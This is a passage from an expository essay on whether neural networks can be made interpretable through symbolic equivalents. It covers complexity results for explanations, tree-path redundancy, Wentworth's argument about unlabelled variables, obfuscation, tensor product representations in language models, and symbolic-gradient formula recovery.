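- At the test on C, it takes one change.
- At the test on B after A is true, it takes two: B has to change, and then C.
- At the test on B after A is false, it takes one.
- At the start, the applicant can keep A and make two changes, or change A and make one more. Both routes take two changes.

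The algorithm visits each test once, so the time it needs is proportional to the size of the diagram.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first type. They compare decision diagrams, single step-function units and ReLU networks with hidden layers, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees as a special case, never test the same input twice on one path.

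| Question about a model | Decision diagram | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k or fewer changes to this input reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular input values guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can k or fewer of the input values guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
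| With some values fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

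Diagrams do better than networks on all four questions, which supports the common belief that trees are easier to interpret. But finding the smallest set of values that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for trees. That question is easy for a single unit, because an algorithm can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision. Counting is hard for a single unit, though, because it amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. So neither trees nor single units are more interpretable in general. Barceló and colleagues don't present computational difficulty as the definitive meaning of interpretability, and they note that their results concern the worst case.

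Some questions are about the model as a whole, such as when a regulator asks whether place of birth can ever affect a loan decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied the smallest set of inputs that settles the output in every case, which contains exactly the inputs that can ever make a difference. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find this set in polynomial time, but finding the smallest set that settles one particular decision is NP-complete. For linear models, finding the set for one decision is easier than finding it for the whole model.

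### The cost of getting the diagram

These comparisons are between a diagram and a network of the same size. Barceló and colleagues measure a diagram by its number of connections and a network by the number of digits in its weights and biases. A polynomial algorithm for diagrams is therefore fast relative to the size of the diagram it receives. For example, an algorithm that takes one step per connection needs 1,000 steps for a diagram with 1,000 connections. But if a network with 1,000 digits of weights is converted into a diagram with 2¹⁰⁰ connections, the same algorithm needs about 10³⁰ steps.

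The results in the table imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can convert every ReLU network into a decision diagram, unless P = NP. With such an algorithm, we could find the fewest changes that reverse a network's decision by converting the network and then solving the problem on the diagram, all in polynomial time. That problem is NP-complete for networks, so every problem in NP would then have a polynomial-time algorithm.

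Converting a decision diagram into a network is easy. A diagram is simple to write as a logical circuit, and Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any logical circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time. Networks can therefore express anything that diagrams can at a similar size, but some compact networks cannot be converted into diagrams efficiently. This is partly why questions about diagrams are easier to answer. The results of Barceló and colleagues don't establish how hard it is to convert a trained network into a diagram.

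### Compiled digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues converted small image classifiers into symbolic equivalents. They trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 16-by-16 images in which each pixel was either black or white. A 3-by-3 filter reduced each image to a 7-by-7 grid, a 2-by-2 filter reduced this to a 3-by-3 grid, and one output unit made the decision. They trained the networks with sigmoid units and then replaced these with step functions, so that every unit's output was 0 or 1. The symbolic equivalents match the step-function networks, which may give different answers from the sigmoid versions.

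The conversion has three stages:

1. Turn each neuron into an ordered decision diagram, in which every path tests the inputs in the same order.
2. Connect these diagrams in the same way as the neurons, which gives one logical circuit for the whole network.
3. Rebuild this circuit gate by gate in a restricted form called a sentential decision diagram.

The restrictions in the third stage make questions about the circuit easy to answer. The parts that feed an "and" gate must not share any inputs, and the parts that feed an "or" gate must never be true together. An algorithm can then count the inputs that make the circuit true by multiplying at "and" gates and adding at "or" gates. The loan neuron is equivalent to "either C is false and at least one of A and B is true, or all three are true". The first part covers 1 × 3 = 3 applicants and the second covers 1. The two parts cannot both be true,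 so the total is 3 + 1 = 4, as before.

The circuit for a network that told 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. It is impractical for a person to read, but a computer can answer questions about it quickly.

Shi and colleagues then trained two networks of the same design to tell 1 from 2, starting from different random weights. For each network, they calculated the average number of pixels that would have to change to reverse its decision.

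| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average pixel changes, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average pixel changes, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most pixel changes that any image needs | 27 | 13 |

The networks differ by only 1.25 percentage points in accuracy, but the first is much more robust. The average in the third row covers all 2²⁵⁶ possible black-and-white images, far too many to test one by one. Nearly all of them look like random noise, so the average over test images is more relevant to normal use. The first network's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.3 over all images to 1.7 over test images. For some test images, changing a single pixel was enough to change the second network's answer.

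Other questions revealed properties of the 0-or-1 network that are hard to see from its weights. Most pixels could push the decision in only one direction. A block of pixels near the middle had no effect, because the decision never depended on the one filter output that used them.

Shi and colleagues also found three white pixels, in an image this network had correctly classified as 0, that guaranteed the classification whatever the other 253 pixels were. They changed the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as 0. This explanation is exact, and it exposes a serious weakness in the network. They concluded that the network had learned which pixels separate the two sets of training images rather than what makes a 0 different from a 1.

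Such a guarantee may be too strict for someone who only cares about realistic images, since it also covers pictures no one would draw. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers guarantees that only have to hold for realistic inputs. These require a second model to recognise which inputs are realistic, and that model may be much more complex than the classifier. The paper proves that finding an explanation can then become NP-hard even if the classifier is a simple decision tree.

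Compiling even a single neuron into a decision diagram is NP-hard, and the exact algorithm may need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿᐟ² for n inputs. Shi and colleagues made it practical for a neuron with 256 inputs by rounding the weights. With weights rounded to two digits, the neuron still distinguished 0 from 1 with about 98.6% accuracy. With five digits, the computer ran out of memory in all ten attempts. Rounding changes the neuron slightly, so the diagram is exact only for the rounded version.

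Some questions don't require the compiled circuit. General-purpose logic solvers can search a network directly for the fewest changes that reverse one decision, and Shi and colleagues say that these solvers can handle larger networks than compilation can. Compilation is better for questions that involve counting, such as the average over all images. A network also has to be compiled only once, and the circuit can then answer any number of questions.

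### Whether a tree path is an explanation

Supporters of decision trees often make the simpler claim that the path an input takes through a tree already explains the output. The statistician Leo Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) tested the claim by comparing paths with minimal sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's values that guarantees the output, whatever the other values are. It is minimal if removing any value would break the guarantee.

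Their simplest example is a tree for "x₁ or x₂". It tests x₁ first, and tests x₂ only if x₁ is 0. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the path is "x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so the output is 1". But x₂ = 1 guarantees the output by itself, so it is the minimal sufficient reason. A person who reads the path as an explanation could easily think x₁ = 0 contributed to the result, even though changing x₁ would not change the output.

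The excess can be much larger. For "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄", the input 1, 0, 1, 1 follows a path with four tests, although x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to determine the output. With more such pairs, a path can test every variable when two values would be enough. This happens even if the tree has no unnecessary parts, because it has to test the variables in some order.

Izza and colleagues looked for the same problem in trees learned from 80 public data sets. In trees built with Interpretable AI's software, limited to six tests per path, an average of 32.1% of paths contained at least one redundant test. In trees built with an older program called ITI, the average was 46.9%. In some trees, more than 85% of paths contained a redundant test. In a longer follow-up, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found redundancy in mathematically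 optimal trees and in example trees from textbooks. They warn that in medicine, unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

A defender of trees can reply that a computer can remove the redundant tests, using an algorithm from Izza and colleagues. The algorithm tries leaving out each test on the path in turn, and drops it if the remaining tests still conflict with every path that leads to a different output. In the four-input example, four paths lead to 0. The test x₃ = 1 rules out two of them and x₄ = 1 rules out the other two, so the tests on x₁ and x₂ are unnecessary. The procedure takes polynomial time. On a laptop, it averaged 0.06 seconds per tree for the first program and 0.29 seconds for the second.

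This doesn't contradict the table's NP-complete entry for diagrams. A reason is minimal if removing any fact from it would mean the decision is no longer guaranteed, but other minimal reasons for the same decision may be shorter or equally long. For the approved loan applicant with an income, savings and no missed payments, any two of these three facts guarantee approval. The order in which the program tries the tests determines which pair it reports to the applicant.

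The trees in these experiments came directly from data, and each test used one input. A tree converted from a ReLU network tests weighted sums, but its paths can be redundant in the same way. In the exclusive-or tree, for example, the path for sums above 1 doesn't need its first test. A program can drop a test from a path if no input that passes the remaining tests reaches a leaf with a different formula. For real-valued inputs, checking one leaf is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The program has to repeat the check for every leaf with a different formula, so the method is only practical if the tree is small enough to build.

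## The case that symbolic form does not make a system readable

The loan diagram and the five-leaf tree for the squaring network are easy to read, but they are also tiny, and the reader knows from the start what their variables mean. According to two of the arguments against the premise that symbolic systems are readable, such examples seem clear because of their small size and familiar variables rather than their symbolic form. A third argument comes from cryptography, where researchers know how to disguise a program so that nobody can feasibly work out how it was written.

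### Removing the names

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts with a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning. In the diagram, the season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram becomes a Bayes net if each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables with arrows to it. A program can then use the net to calculate how likely one thing is given another.

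The calculation never uses the words. Wentworth notes that the same mathematics and code could describe his sleep.

| Variable | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | season | season |
| V2 | sprinkler | room temperature |
| V3 | rain | exercise |
| V4 | wet pavement | sleep quality |
| V5 | slippery pavement | productivity the next day |

Suppose that in the current season V2 is on with probability 0.2 and V3, independently, with probability 0.5, and that V4 is on whenever at least one of them is. The probability that V4 is on is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If we find V4 on, the probability that V3 is on rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If we then find V2 on too, it drops back to 0.5, because V2 is enough to account for V4. In the first reading, wet pavement is evidence of rain until we learn that the sprinkler was on. In the second, a good night's sleep is evidence of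 exercise until we learn that the bedroom was at a comfortable temperature.

Someone who has only the names V1 to V5 can do all of this arithmetic and ask what would happen if V2 were off, but can't tell whether they are reasoning about pavements or sleep. Wentworth thinks interpretability is about connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world. With a neural network, success might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. The corresponding task for a Bayes net is to delete the names and work out what each node stands for, and he claims we are no better at this than at the task for neurons.

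A node's name can also be wrong. The mathematics does not guarantee that a node called "tree" responds to trees, and checking this takes the same work as checking a neuron. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that deep learning has overtaken symbolic methods, since a network's unlabelled units at least make it obvious that we don't know what they represent.

The concern is much older than deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) accused AI researchers of fooling themselves with the names in their own programs. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He advised calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that it does part of the job of understanding. In another of his examples, repeated in *Truly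 Part of You*, a program represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming one symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott wrote "looks much more dubious". He ridiculed three bad habits of this kind and, as Ireson-Paine notes in a summary with the same title, admitted to having them himself.

McDermott and Wentworth use the same test for different purposes. McDermott wanted to expose programs that did far less than their names implied. Wentworth's Bayes net may work well, and renaming its variables changes only how much a person knows about it.

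A symbolic equivalent produced by conversion is hard to read even without the renaming. Aytekin's tree for the two crescents starts by testing a weighted sum of x and y. We know what x and y are, but that sum has no name. If the inputs are pixels, even a single input means very little.

Even when a model's inputs are accurately named, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from their weights. In Lipton's example of a linear model that predicts the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

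### Replies about where names come from

Several people who replied to Wentworth objected that removing the names from a hand-built model removes real information. The model's designers decide how each symbol connects to the data. For example, "season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. On this view, a reader without the names no longer knows what process the model describes.

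The objection works for the sprinkler diagram, but Wentworth responded by extending his argument to ordinary software. Variables in large programs stop matching what they supposedly represent, and he thinks many common bugs arise this way. If the valve sensor breaks, a program's "sprinkler" variable can read "off" while the lawn is getting wet. He conceded that the problem is much worse in generated systems of the same size. One reader replied that this undermined the post's title, since nobody had claimed that hand-built systems were perfectly interpretable. Another added that people can correct a programmer's mistake more easily than a labelling process they can't inspect. Both points seem right, though they support human design more than symbolic form.

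Wentworth answered that a fair comparison must use symbolic systems that can solve the problems people solve with deep learning. Hand-coded models can't, so the relevant systems are those whose structure a computer generates from data, and no designer has given their symbols meanings. Symbolic equivalents of trained networks are systems of this kind. Their inputs and outputs keep whatever meaning they had in the network, but everything in between is unlabeled.

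A different objection is that people can learn a lot about a system without knowing what its symbols stand for. An engineer might recognise that one part of a program computes a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and replace that part with a standard library routine. Some participants therefore distinguished structural interpretability from the interpretability of names. People can follow the structure of a program that draws handwritten characters by combining strokes, whatever its variables are called.

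This is a fair limit on Wentworth's definition. The labels argument mainly concerns one of the things people want from an explanation, which is to know what the parts stand for. A refused applicant who asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision needs names only for the inputs and the output. An engineer who wants to explain to a colleague why the model went wrong also needs names for the parts in between. One reader gave the example of explaining that the pavement is wet because node 129368 is near 1. That explanation would allow predictions, but it would give an outsider no argument to check.

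The participants also disagreed about what "interpretable" means. One of them described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and called it interpretable because anyone can see in advance that it will fail on bare trees in winter. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because it doesn't reliably track trees, so "tree detector" is a false interpretation of it. They agreed about how the detector behaves, but not about whether being able to predict its errors is enough to make it interpretable.

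### When the system is too large to read

Names would not be enough to make a very large system readable. One participant in the discussion imagined a Bayes net with a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. Somebody who read one description a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to read them all, and would still have to work out how the nodes interact.

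Lipton doubts that rules or trees are interpretable merely because of their form. He says a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network. He accepts that the "reasonable time" in his definition of simulatability is subjective, but he thinks the disagreement can only span several orders of magnitude because human mental capacity is limited. For example, people may disagree about whether 50 rules are too many to work through, but they are unlikely to disagree about 50 billion.

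Lipton gives no worked example, but a committee vote can serve as one. Suppose 21 people vote yes or no, and a motion passes with at least 11 yes votes. A single step-function unit can compute the result with weights of 1 and a bias of −11. If each rule may only list people who voted yes, an equivalent rule set needs a separate rule for every possible group of 11 members, or 352,716 rules in total. Each rule is easy to understand, but the full list is much harder to read than the unit.

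The list in this example is long partly because it is written in a symbolic language without counting. With counting, the same rule is "at least 11 of the 21 voted yes", which is also a symbolic expression. Lipton's point therefore counts against particular rule lists and trees, but it doesn't show that every symbolic version of a compact network is unwieldy.

A program synthesis researcher objected to Wentworth's claim, citing work by Osbert Bastani that approximates learned models with decision trees. Another participant doubted that this would help with a tree that approximated the large language model GPT-3. They argued that a person could follow any one decision but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. Prediction would be even harder if the tree wrote out its reasoning step by step, with each output becoming part of the next input. The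 researcher replied that being able to trace a decision back through a tree is already an advantage over a neural network, and that a similar criticism applies to any large software system.

How much tracing a path helps depends on what the tree tests. If each test compares one named feature with a threshold, someone can follow a path of ten tests in a minute. But in a tree converted from a ReLU network, each test uses a weighted sum. For the image network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, a complete path tests 64 sums of 784 terms each, which takes 50,176 multiplications, and the formulas at the leaf take another 7,840. Following one image through the tree therefore takes 58,016 multiplications, slightly more than the 50,816 needed to run the network.

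Some of the difficulty may lie in the task itself. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that trained networks are hard to interpret because of the domain they learn, not because of their structure. Matrix arithmetic is, according to the essay, by far the easiest to understand of the known ways to build general intelligence, whereas in a system modelled on biological neurons, just reading the strength of a connection could be a massive undertaking. The essay's evidence includes small networks that researchers have fully reverse-engineered, although its author is less sure about the role of the domain than about some other claims. If the domain is responsible, a symbolic version that preserves everything a network has learned about a complicated domain must contain that complexity too.

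People could instead push a system towards symbolic form during training. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* also doubts that this would work, arguing that a gentle push leaves the result almost as messy as before and a hard one cripples the system. It allows that somebody might find a useful setting in between. Neither essay tests its claim with an experiment, so both offer reasons for doubt rather than evidence that readable symbolic systems can't handle complicated tasks.

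### Programs disguised on purpose

Programmers who want to protect their code often replace its names with meaningless ones. This only slows a determined reader, and researchers have started using language models to undo the renaming. Cryptographers have a much stronger technique called indistinguishability obfuscation.

An obfuscator takes a circuit and returns a disguised circuit that gives the same outputs. It guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no feasible computation given the disguised version of one can tell which of the two it came from noticeably better than by random guessing. If one circuit is smaller, idle gates can be added until the sizes match.

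This hides how the two circuits differ in form, but not what they compute. Anyone can run an obfuscated exclusive-or circuit on its four possible inputs and recover its truth table. For such a small function, an obfuscator could even satisfy the guarantee by always returning the same standard circuit, which might be readable.

The guarantee has stranger consequences for longer inputs. Suppose a public scrambling function turns any 128-bit input into 256 bits that nobody can feasibly distinguish from random bits. Program P stores one 256-bit value and returns yes only if scrambling its input produces that value. Program Z always returns no and is padded with idle gates to match P's size.

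1. If the stored value came from scrambling a secret password, P says yes to that password.
2. If somebody picked the stored value at random instead, P almost certainly never says yes. The function can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the chance of hitting one of them is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. P then behaves exactly like Z.
3. By the guarantee, nobody can feasibly tell the disguised version of this second P from the disguised version of Z.
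4. Nobody can feasibly tell scrambled values from random ones either, so the disguised version of the first P also looks the same as that of Z.

An auditor could therefore see every gate in the circuit and still have no feasible way to find out whether any input makes it output yes. The circuit is as symbolic as any other, so this is the clearest counterexample to the claim that symbolic systems are readable. The counterexample depends on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and the known constructions are far too slow for everyday software.

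The result has little bearing on ordinary trained networks, because training adjusts weights to fit data and does not run an obfuscator. A trained network may be hard to read for other reasons, but the theorem is no reason to expect it to be as hard to read as an obfuscated program.

An unreadable program may have a readable equivalent. Whoever disguised P still has the original, which fits on a few lines. Similarly, a network that converts into an unreadable set of rules might have a short, clear equivalent that nobody has found.

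Obfuscation doesn't show that networks are more readable than symbolic systems either. Barceló and colleagues' circuit-to-network conversion would turn the obfuscated circuit into a network that is just as hard to read.

### What the form can contribute

The arguments from names, size and obfuscation all support the view that symbolic form is not enough to make a system readable. They don't establish the stronger claim in the title of Wentworth's post, that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than the alternatives, because two systems can both be hard to read while one is much harder than the other.

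One such objection appears in a comment under Wentworth's post. Suppose a probabilistic program needs 5 parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000. The program is plainly easier to interpret, even if its parameters are unlabelled. If the program needed a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion, the program might still be easier to interpret, but saying so would be misleading because nobody could read either. The commenter suggested "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" as a more defensible title.

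That version fits the evidence better. It also explains why the two sides could misunderstand each other. People who call probabilistic programs interpretable are usually thinking of today's programs, which have a handful of meaningful parameters. The commenter expects that a probabilistic program with general, human-level abilities would have billions of unlabelled nodes that a computer had inferred from data.

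Another reply was that even a huge and illegible Bayes net produces its answers in a constrained way, through an inference procedure that people understand. Wentworth partly accepted this. He wrote that if researchers found that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on some large Bayes net, that would be a huge amount of progress, even if they still mostly didn't understand the net itself. Someone who uses a Bayes net directly already knows the inference algorithm. He added that, leaving the inference algorithm aside, a neural network and a Bayes net have basically the same structure, since both are circuits in which each part depends directly on only a few others.

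From the known procedure, a reader can learn something about every number in the net. In the sprinkler diagram, 0.5 is the probability that V3 is on in a particular season, and anyone with suitable records could check it without looking at the rest of the diagram. This is true whatever V3 stands for. A single weight in a trained network has no such meaning on its own, and converting the network into a decision tree doesn't help, because the numbers in the tree are still the network's weights, multiplied and added together.

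Barceló and colleagues found that decision diagrams did better than networks of the same size, which is a more precise reason to think that form matters. Their comparisons don't involve names, so the argument about labels doesn't apply to this result.

A large symbolic system can also be useful to people who don't understand all of it. One participant pointed to the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. He argued that each is too complex for any one person to understand fully, but far easier to interpret than a learned neural model. People designed these programs and learned how to extend them as their understanding improved. He acknowledged that getting a computer to build such systems is the difficult part, and that program synthesis is still at an early stage.

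## The case that trained networks contain readable symbolic structure

Some researchers look for short, clear descriptions of one part or aspect of a trained network, such as how it stores a sentence or which steps it takes on one task. They then test whether the network behaves as the description predicts. Converting the whole network into rules would miss these descriptions.

### Fillers and roles

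A network that handles language or arithmetic has to store the order of symbols as well as the symbols themselves. If it stored a pair of letters by adding a number for each, with A = 1 and C = 3, then AC and CA would both become 4. Adding word vectors would likewise give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector.

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced a solution called the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In the string CA, the fillers are the letters C and A, and the roles are "first" and "second". Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product of two vectors is a table of every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second, so (2, 5) and (1, 3) give a table with the rows (2, 6) and (5, 15). A structure's encoding is the sum of the tables for all its filler-role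 pairs.

In the simplest version, each letter is a single number, "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1):

- C in first place gives 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0).
- A in second place gives 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 1).
- CA is the sum, (3, 1).

AC comes out as (1, 3), so the order is no longer lost.

The vectors in a trained network never look this tidy. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, therefore let the sum be stretched, rotated and shifted:

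encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for the i-th filler and its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Suppose W and b turn (p, q) into (2p + q + 5, q − p). Then CA becomes (12, −2) and AC becomes (10, 2). The structure is still there, although nobody could read the letters off these numbers. Replacing C with B in first place changes the vector by (−2, +1), whatever the second letter is. The vector goes from (12, −2) for CA to (10, −1) for BA, and from (13, −1) for CB to (11, 0) for BB.

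The formula is hard to satisfy because it fits only if each letter makes the same contribution every time it fills a given role. Without any restriction on how a network's states may represent symbols, one could fit almost any algorithm to the network.

### Putting the formula in the network's place

McCoy and colleagues test the formula with a method called DISCOVER. In the simplest case, the network has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector into the output. The method has three steps:

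1. Propose a set of roles. In the list Q M Z C, the role of M could be "second from the left", "third from the right" or both at once.
2. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's encodings come as close as possible to the network's own.
3. For new inputs, feed the formula's encoding into the network's own decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

Their first test used ten recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. With roles that count positions from both ends, the formula gave at least 99.98% correct outputs in all ten. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, but counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense because the reversed list begins with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role also failed, since that records which letters are present but not their order. A scheme that defined each letter's role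 by its two neighbours did worse than counting from both ends, even though it had 729 roles against 21, so the number of roles does not explain the success.

McCoy and colleagues then tested four types of network on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. Counting from both ends averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of task and network, and above 99% in the other eleven.

Large language models are harder to test because they produce a vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence stores the sentence. They examined seven models with public weights, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, and trained a separate network to rebuild the sentence from that vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", this network succeeded every time, and it did just as well with the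 vectors produced by the formula.

The separate network rebuilt 71% of longer, grammatically varied sentences from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the vectors the formula produced. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors follow the formula imperfectly and that the formula supplies a cleaner version of the same structure. Their reading is reasonable, but the experiment can't show that the language model itself uses the structure, because a different network rebuilt the sentences.

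They therefore replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the input at all 25 layers and had the model generate its answer from the replacements. They kept the original vectors only for wording that was the same in every question.

| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Problems such as 7 + −6 × 3 | above 96% |
| Logic | Choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
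| Computer code | Predicting what a short Python program returns | above 96% |
| Language | Turning an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Language | Turning the past tense into the present | above 96% |
| Language | Turning a statement into a question | above 96% |

With the best set of roles, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. These roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector represented the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. Roles that covered only the token itself did worse, so GPT-OSS seems to store several pieces of information in each vector.

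These scores measure how many answers are correct, not how often they match the original model's. The difference hardly matters for networks that are almost always right. But GPT-OSS gets 24% of the logic problems wrong, and a similar score with the formula doesn't guarantee the same mistakes. Someone who wants to know why the model makes mistakes would also need to compare the errors.

### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

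Because the formula is a sum, researchers can replace one part with another. To turn "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", they subtract the contribution of "clever" as an adjective describing the subject and add its contribution as an adjective describing the object. If the network uses this structure, it should respond as if it had received the second sentence.

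In GPT-OSS, such an edit changes the vectors of several tokens at many layers. When McCoy and colleagues moved adjectives this way, the model gave the intended output in 98.0% of cases. Moving a relative clause succeeded in 95.8% of cases, even though a verb in the clause had to change from singular to plural to match its new noun. Moving a prepositional phrase succeeded in 89.2%. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

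The edits also showed where GPT-OSS stores the information. Editing a word's own vectors was usually enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a new position also required editing the vectors of other words; otherwise, accuracy dropped substantially.

This partly answers the argument about names. A node is called "sprinkler" only because somebody typed that name, but an analyst who labels part of a vector "adjective describing the object" can test the label by moving that part and checking whether the model's sentence changes accordingly.

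A different explanation of these results is that the network stores "C in third place" as a single unit, unrelated to C in other places or to other letters in third place. McCoy and colleagues checked this by refitting the formula without lists that had C in third place, then testing it on lists that did. If the pairings were unrelated units, the formula could not work out the missing ones. It could do no better than putting the leftover letters into the leftover places at random, which is right one time in six if three pairings are missing. The formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were transformers trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic.

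The networks' training data included those pairings, so they were new only to the formula. Earlier studies found that networks often make errors on pairings that were absent from training. For instance, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. The formula can therefore describe a network accurately on familiar inputs without showing that the network will handle unfamiliar ones.

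### What the formula leaves unexplained

The decoder stays neural throughout, so the formula shows how GPT-OSS stores −2 + 3 × −4, but not how it gets from there to −14. The formula also doesn't explain how the network produces its vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

The formula fits on one line but has many constants. The smallest vectors among the seven language models have 1,600 numbers, so if each filler and each role had ten numbers, W alone would need 160,000. This large number of constants makes the formula similar to the network written out as a program. But different roles fit a network that copies and one that reverses, so finding them does reveal something about the particular network.

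The analysts have to propose the roles, so the method can't find a structure that nobody has thought of. It can also accept roles that are too detailed. If a network recorded only positions from the left, roles that count from both ends would still fit it perfectly. A 2020 version of the method learned the roles automatically, but McCoy and colleagues didn't use it here because they wanted to study how networks represent a known structure.

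All the tasks were fully systematic, meaning a simple conventional program could do each without error. Most uses of natural language aren't like this. McCoy and colleagues leave open how networks represent only partly regular material, and suspect that departures from exact symbols may be useful there. They see networks as approaching symbolic systems without quite becoming them. The 90.3% average fits that view, since a true symbolic system would follow every edit.

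### The quantity behind a decision

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, by Sebastian Wetzel, presents a method for finding a formula for the concept that a single neuron encodes. A classifier's output neuron may compute φ(g), where g is a simple quantity, such as x₁² + 2x₂², and φ is a complicated transformation. Finding a formula that matches the output would therefore require finding φ as well as g. Wetzel avoids this by comparing gradients, which list how fast a function changes as each input changes.

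At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the gradient of g is (2, 4). Suppose the neuron computes g³ instead. Its gradient there is 3g² times as long, and since g = 3, this gives 27 × (2, 4) = (54, 108). The gradient is much longer but points in the same direction. This holds for any smooth φ that always increases, so a formula whose gradients point the same way as the neuron's at every input captures the same concept. The method therefore has three steps:

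1. Remove the final sigmoid and calculate the neuron's gradient at each data point.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Search for a formula with matching directions, using a program that repeatedly modifies its best candidates. Each formula can have up to 30 parts, including variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sines and exponentials.

Wetzel trained a network on 10,000 points, labelled by whether x₁² + 2x₂² was greater than 1. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, with about a million weights and biases in total. The search recovered x₁² + 2x₂². Across six such experiments, with two to six inputs, Wetzel counts four exact recoveries and two good approximations.

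One of the approximations may be better than it looks. The labels depended on whether x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] was greater than 1, and the search returned x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²]. When the denominator is positive, the fraction is greater than 1 exactly when this difference is greater than 0. Both formulas therefore give the same boundary, and the network could fit the labels equally well by learning either one.

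A seventh experiment shows why it matters which formula the network uses. In every data point, the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were either both above 1 or both below 1. A formula fitted directly to the labels used only x₁x₂, while Wetzel's method found that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Both rules fit the data, but they can disagree elsewhere. If the network's threshold is about 2, a point with x₁x₂ = 1.2 and x₃x₄ = 0.3 passes the first rule and fails the second, so the first rule would mispredict the network's answer. A tree trained to imitate a network's answers carries a similar risk.

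The method recovers g but not φ or the threshold, which need a separate and much easier fit. It is less clear how far the method extends beyond these experiments, because a short formula generated the labels in the first six and the seventh used simple products. A network that recognises faces may not depend on any quantity that people could write as a formula with 30 parts.

### Interactions between inputs

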